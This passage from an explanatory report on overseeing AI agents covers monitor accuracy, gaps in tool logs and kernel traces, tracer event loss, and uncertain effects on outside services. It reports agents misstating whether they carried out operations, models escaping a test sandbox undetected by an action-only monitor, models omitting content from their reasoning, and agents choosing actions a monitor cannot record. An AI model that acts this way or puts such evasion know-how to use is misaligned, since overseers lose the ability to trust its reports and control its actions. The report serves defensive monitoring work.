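Whether the monitor is accurate enough depends on what the overseer uses it to decide. Suppose a hidden job would cause $50,000 of damage, and a $2 review would prevent it. Skipping the review of an unflagged call would then cost about $5 on average, so every call is worth reviewing and the monitor saves nothing. If the monitor missed fewer than about 4% of hidden jobs, that average would fall below $2 and the overseer could skip the unflagged calls. Half of the alarms would be correct if the false alarm rate were about 0.09%.

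A claim about a long period requires a much lower error rate. Suppose the overseer removes every job the monitor flagged, then claims that none of the 10,000 calls left a hidden job. If the monitor misses one job on average in that many calls, and its errors are independent, the claim has about a 37% chance of being true. For a 95% chance, the monitor must miss no more than about 0.5% of hidden jobs.

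Establishing such a rate takes a large test. If a monitor catches every one of 598 planted jobs, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.5% of jobs of that kind. Current tests are often much smaller. In one test, Dai and colleagues' checker detected 64 of 66 altered records, a miss rate of about 3%. It flagged none of the 84 unaltered records, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, or about 350 false alarms in 10,000 calls.

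These calculations also assume that the calls resemble the test cases and that the errors are independent. If the monitor misses the job that one script adds, it may miss it every time the script runs. The problem is worse if an agent knows what the monitor records and chooses only actions whose effects won't appear there. The monitor would then miss all of those effects, even if it had missed only 0.5% of the planted jobs. An error rate meant to cover such an agent has to come from tests in which someone tries to evade the monitor.

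## What records of agent activity miss in practice

A tool log that can omit effects may still record nearly everything that matters. Researchers have begun to measure how much these logs leave out, mostly by staging attacks or faults whose effects they know, so their figures apply more to difficult cases than to ordinary work.

### Effects that never reach the model

A tool's result passes through the harness before the model reads it, and information can be lost on the way. Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026) followed the effects of known software flaws along this path in *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*. They matched agents' tools, and the libraries those tools depend on, to a public vulnerability database and found 52 cases involving 49 open-source projects. For each case, they built an input and an environment to trigger the flaw, ran a complete agent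 task, and traced it from the user's input to the agent's later actions.

The flaw had a security effect in 51 of the 52 cases. For example, a tool meant to read files from only one folder might read a file outside it. The table shows how far the effects spread.

| Farthest point where the effect was identifiable | Effects | Why it went no farther |
|---|---|---|
| What the model read | 32 (63%) | Does not apply |
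| The tool's return path | 15 (29%) | The harness removed or replaced the content (9), or lost it while converting an image or other embedded data (6) |
| The running program or its surroundings | 4 (8%) | The tool left it out of its result (4) |

A log of what the model read would contain some trace of 32 effects, and a log of the tools' raw results would contain some trace of 47. Much of the difference comes from redaction, which can keep a secret from the model but also removes the evidence that a tool obtained it.

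These shares do not estimate what happens in ordinary use, because every case began with a known flaw and an input designed to trigger it. Ji and colleagues state that they did not estimate how often normal work would trigger such flaws. The types of flaw probably affect the shares too. In 32 cases (not necessarily the 32 in the table), the effect exposed information, and a tool that reads the wrong file will often return its contents. Only 15 effects changed something outside the program, and there is less reason for a tool's result to mention such a change. A sample with more of these changes might contain more effects that are missing from the tool's result.

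The researchers also built a tool that runs the flawed and corrected versions of the software under the same conditions and compares them, much as an impact measure compares an action with inaction. On a separate test set, the tool correctly located the farthest point reached by 24 of 28 effects.

### When the agent's account is wrong

Some overseers read only the agent's final message. *LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares such messages with the actual state of the machine and calls a mismatch an "execution hallucination." The agent may say it refused an operation that it carried out, or say it complied when nothing changed.

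The agent OpenClaw received 117 harmful requests on a real Ubuntu system, such as stopping the service that allows remote logins. Six models powered the agent in turn, with three runs per request. Before and after each conversation, the test system ran commands to inspect the machine, and a language model judged from the results whether the requested operation had happened. A separate judge read only the request and the agent's final reply. The test system restored the machine between tests.

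| Model | Any mismatch | Operation done, but not acknowledged | Operation claimed, but not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.7% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 3.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 8.0% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.9% | 2.9% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 10.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 3.2% | 4.9% |

The agents carried out between 41% and 72% of the requests, depending on the model. For 5 to 8% of the operations they carried out, the judge counted the agent's reply as noncompliant (the table's third column), so someone who relied on the replies would have missed these operations. Zhang and colleagues describe these cases as verbal refusals, but some may not have been refusals, because the judge also counted a reply as noncompliant if the agent agreed to the request without confirming that it was done.

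The mismatch rates may also be too high. People rechecked 351 cases and found errors in 2.0% of the machine-state labels and 4.0% of the reply labels. The researchers argue that mislabeling the machine's state is too rare to explain the mismatches, but an error in either label can create one. If both kinds of error occurred at random, they would produce a false mismatch in about 6% of the cases where the reply and the machine agreed. The true mismatch rate would then be roughly 2 to 5%, rather than the reported 8 to 10%.

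Every request was harmful, so the results provide little evidence of how accurately agents report ordinary work. They also cover only the final reply. Many of the mismatches would be visible in the tool log, which would normally contain the command.

### Which record holds the evidence

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, compared how an agent's transcript and a kernel trace each help detect attacks. They recorded 4,047 sessions, which included 17 attack scenarios and harmless work. Each session ran in its own isolated container, so every traced event belonged to a known session.

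They then tested ten detectors on the transcript (with the user's prompt and the tools' descriptions), on the kernel trace, and on both together. Each score below is the probability, averaged over the detectors, that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless session, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Attack | Transcript | Kernel trace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly writing credentials to a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
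| Manipulating references in retrieved text | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

In the first attack, the transcript contains neither the reading of the credentials nor the writing. In the second, the effect is entirely in the text and leaves no distinctive pattern of system calls. Using both records gave the highest score for 11 of the 12 types of attack.

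This is good evidence for keeping both records, but the study can't detect effects that both miss. A session counted as an attack only if the recorded evidence contained the attack's effect. Nearly all the other sessions with a planted attack counted as harmless.

### Events lost under load

A kernel trace can miss events when programs produce them faster than the tracer can save them. Once its buffer is full, the tracer discards new events or overwrites old ones. *WOOTdroid* (2026), which presents an Android tracer, warns that overwriting happens silently and that a single missed connection can break the chain from a suspicious file to its destination.

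Houssel and colleagues used deliberately heavy bursts, but simpler programs also cause losses. An older study, *eAudit* by Sekar, Kimm and Aich, tested tracers on a simulated mail server and on a script that repeatedly starts a small command. On the mail server, CamFlow failed to record about 66% of file creations and deletions, and ProvBPF, a similar system, failed to record about 98%. Adding pauses to the programs reduced the losses, which shows that the rate of events was the main cause. CamFlow recorded everything only when the programs ran about 8 to 16 times more slowly. Linux's standard audit tool lost nothing, but only because it slowed the programs by a factor of five to eight.

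Compiling the Linux kernel was the test most like a coding agent's work. Sysdig, a widely used tracer, mostly kept up, while Tracee and Tetragon lost a significant share of events. In the mail server test, those two lost about 90% of events. The researchers' own tracer, eAudit, lost no events in any test, on up to 12 processor cores.

Tracee, Tetragon and eAudit all use eBPF, which Houssel and colleagues consider the most promising way to capture events for provenance. But events can still be lost after capture. Without its improved buffers, eAudit lost more than half of the events in many tests on several cores.

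Even a small loss can matter when a conclusion depends on several events. *Diagnosing applications' I/O behavior through system call observability* (2023) reports a database test in which about 19 million of 549 million system calls, or 3.5%, were lost. Linking `run_tests.sh` to the deletion of the old logs (E5) takes at least four events: the script's write to the job file, cron's reading of it, the start of the job and the deletion. If events were lost at random at this rate, the chance of having all four on record would be 0.965⁴, or about 87%. At a loss rate of 66%, it would be about 1%. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so these figures are only a rough guide.

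Most agent sessions probably don't strain a tracer this much. The sessions that King and colleagues recorded averaged about 3,500 events. But a large compilation can produce millions, and Sekar and colleagues warn that attackers may deliberately create a heavy load.

A tracer should at least report how many records it drops. *uringscope* (2026) presents a tracer for a fast Linux input and output interface and includes a counter of dropped records. If the counter is at zero, an overseer can rule out dropped records as a source of gaps, but otherwise the overseer shouldn't claim that nothing happened beyond what was recorded.

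### Monitors that see only actions

A monitor with an accurate record of an agent's actions may still misjudge them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that language models now commonly monitor an agent by reviewing its tool calls and their outputs, its written reasoning, or both. A monitor that receives only the actions has to infer their purpose.

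The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests new models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes a test in which models tried to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. Recent models escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm much more often than earlier ones. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

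The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused, which were the majority for one model, so they don't estimate how often agents would try to escape in normal use. But they suggest that a monitor that worked on last year's models may not work as well on new ones.

Monitors have more evidence when they can also read the agent's reasoning, but that reasoning is becoming less complete too. AISI found that recent models can solve harder problems than earlier models without writing out their reasoning, and are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to.

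### Calls to services that someone else runs

Neither a kernel trace nor an agent's reasoning can show what happened on another company's server. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes eight ways an agent's effects on outside services can be inconsistent with the outcome of its task. Even if every tool works as designed, effects may occur twice, fail to occur, or remain after the agent abandons the task.

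Suppose an agent calls a tool to pay a $500 invoice. The payment goes through, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The harness records the outcome as unknown and retries the payment. The retry also succeeds, so the supplier receives $1,000. The log contains one unanswered call and one successful call, exactly as it would if the first payment had failed.

Retrying was not obviously a mistake, because every alternative carries a risk as well.

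| What the harness does after the missing reply | If the first payment went through | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Pays again | The supplier receives the money twice | The supplier receives the money once |
| Assumes it paid | The supplier receives the money once | The invoice stays unpaid |
| Abandons the task and requests a refund | The money comes back | The agent may get a refund for a payment it never made |
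| Abandons the task without requesting a refund | The payment survives the abandoned task | Nothing happens |

Each choice works in one case and fails in the other. Waiting avoids the choice but leaves the task unfinished. The payment service can solve this by accepting the same identifier with both attempts, so it recognizes the second as a repeat and returns the original result. It can also offer a way to check whether the first payment went through.

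In other cases the outcome is known but the agent can't reverse it. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is nonrefundable. A log that marks both bookings as successful and the trip as abandoned doesn't by itself show that the €900 is gone.

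Trofimov and Novikov identify four limits on what a caller can guarantee if all it can do is send a call and read the reply:

- If the tool offers no reliable way to establish an uncertain outcome, the caller can't finish the task and also rule out duplicated, missing or leftover effects.
- If two agents make irreversible changes whose order matters, and nothing coordinates them, the caller has no general way to repair a conflict.
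- If an outsider has already reacted to an effect, undoing the effect doesn't undo the reaction. For example, a supplier may act on an offer that the agent later withdraws.
- If a task needs irreversible effects from several tools, the caller can't ensure that either all of them happen or none do. A crash may occur after the first.

The paper derives these limits from its definitions and leaves formal proofs to later work. It does not measure how often any of the eight problems occurs.

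Tools could help by declaring the properties a caller needs to know. The MCP standard provides four optional hints that a server can use to indicate whether a tool only reads, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with outside systems. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov queried 9,234 remote servers in the official MCP registry. Of these, 4,838 returned tools, 98,291 in total.

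About 74% of the tools included at least one hint, but a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every hint for all of them. Without that publisher, the share falls to 53%. The hint about destructive actions is meaningful only for tools that aren't marked as read-only, and just 12.9% of all tools had a meaningful value for it.

Better use of the hints would not be enough. A hint can mark a tool as safe to call repeatedly, but it doesn't supply an identifier for recognizing repeated calls. No hint provides a way to check whether an action happened or to undo it. A newer, experimental part of MCP gives the caller a reference number for checking on a task, but if the reply containing that number gets lost, the caller again doesn't know the outcome.

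Trofimov and Novikov never called the tools, so they didn't test whether the hints are true. Shi and colleagues found that about one in nine of the MCP descriptions they studied conflicted with the code, which gives some reason to doubt the hints. Trofimov and Novikov also left out 9,454 servers that had no remote address to query.

### Which omissions better instruments would cure

An overseer can fix many of the omissions on machines they control. Recording raw tool results before the harness edits them would have preserved some trace of 15 more of the 51 effects that Ji and colleagues studied. These logs need strict access controls because they would contain the secrets that redaction removes. Inspecting the machine can expose a false account from the agent, but only for changes that someone thought to check. Better buffers prevent most lost events, and a counter shows when events are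 still missing. Better records help less when a monitor already has a record of the actions but misjudges their purpose.

If an outside service's reply never arrives, no instrument on the agent's machine can reliably establish what the service did. In the running example, the overseer can trace the installer's request to the package server (E2), but only the server's operator can say what the server did with it. The overseer therefore needs the operator to provide a status check, an identifier for repeated requests or access to the server's log. Even the operator may not know how other people reacted to an effect.

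Where to spend effort therefore depends on what the agent does. For a coding agent that mostly changes files on its company's machines, better logging and tracing would probably close most of the known gaps. For an agent that pays invoices or books travel, choosing services that can confirm what happened and requiring approval before irreversible calls may matter more.
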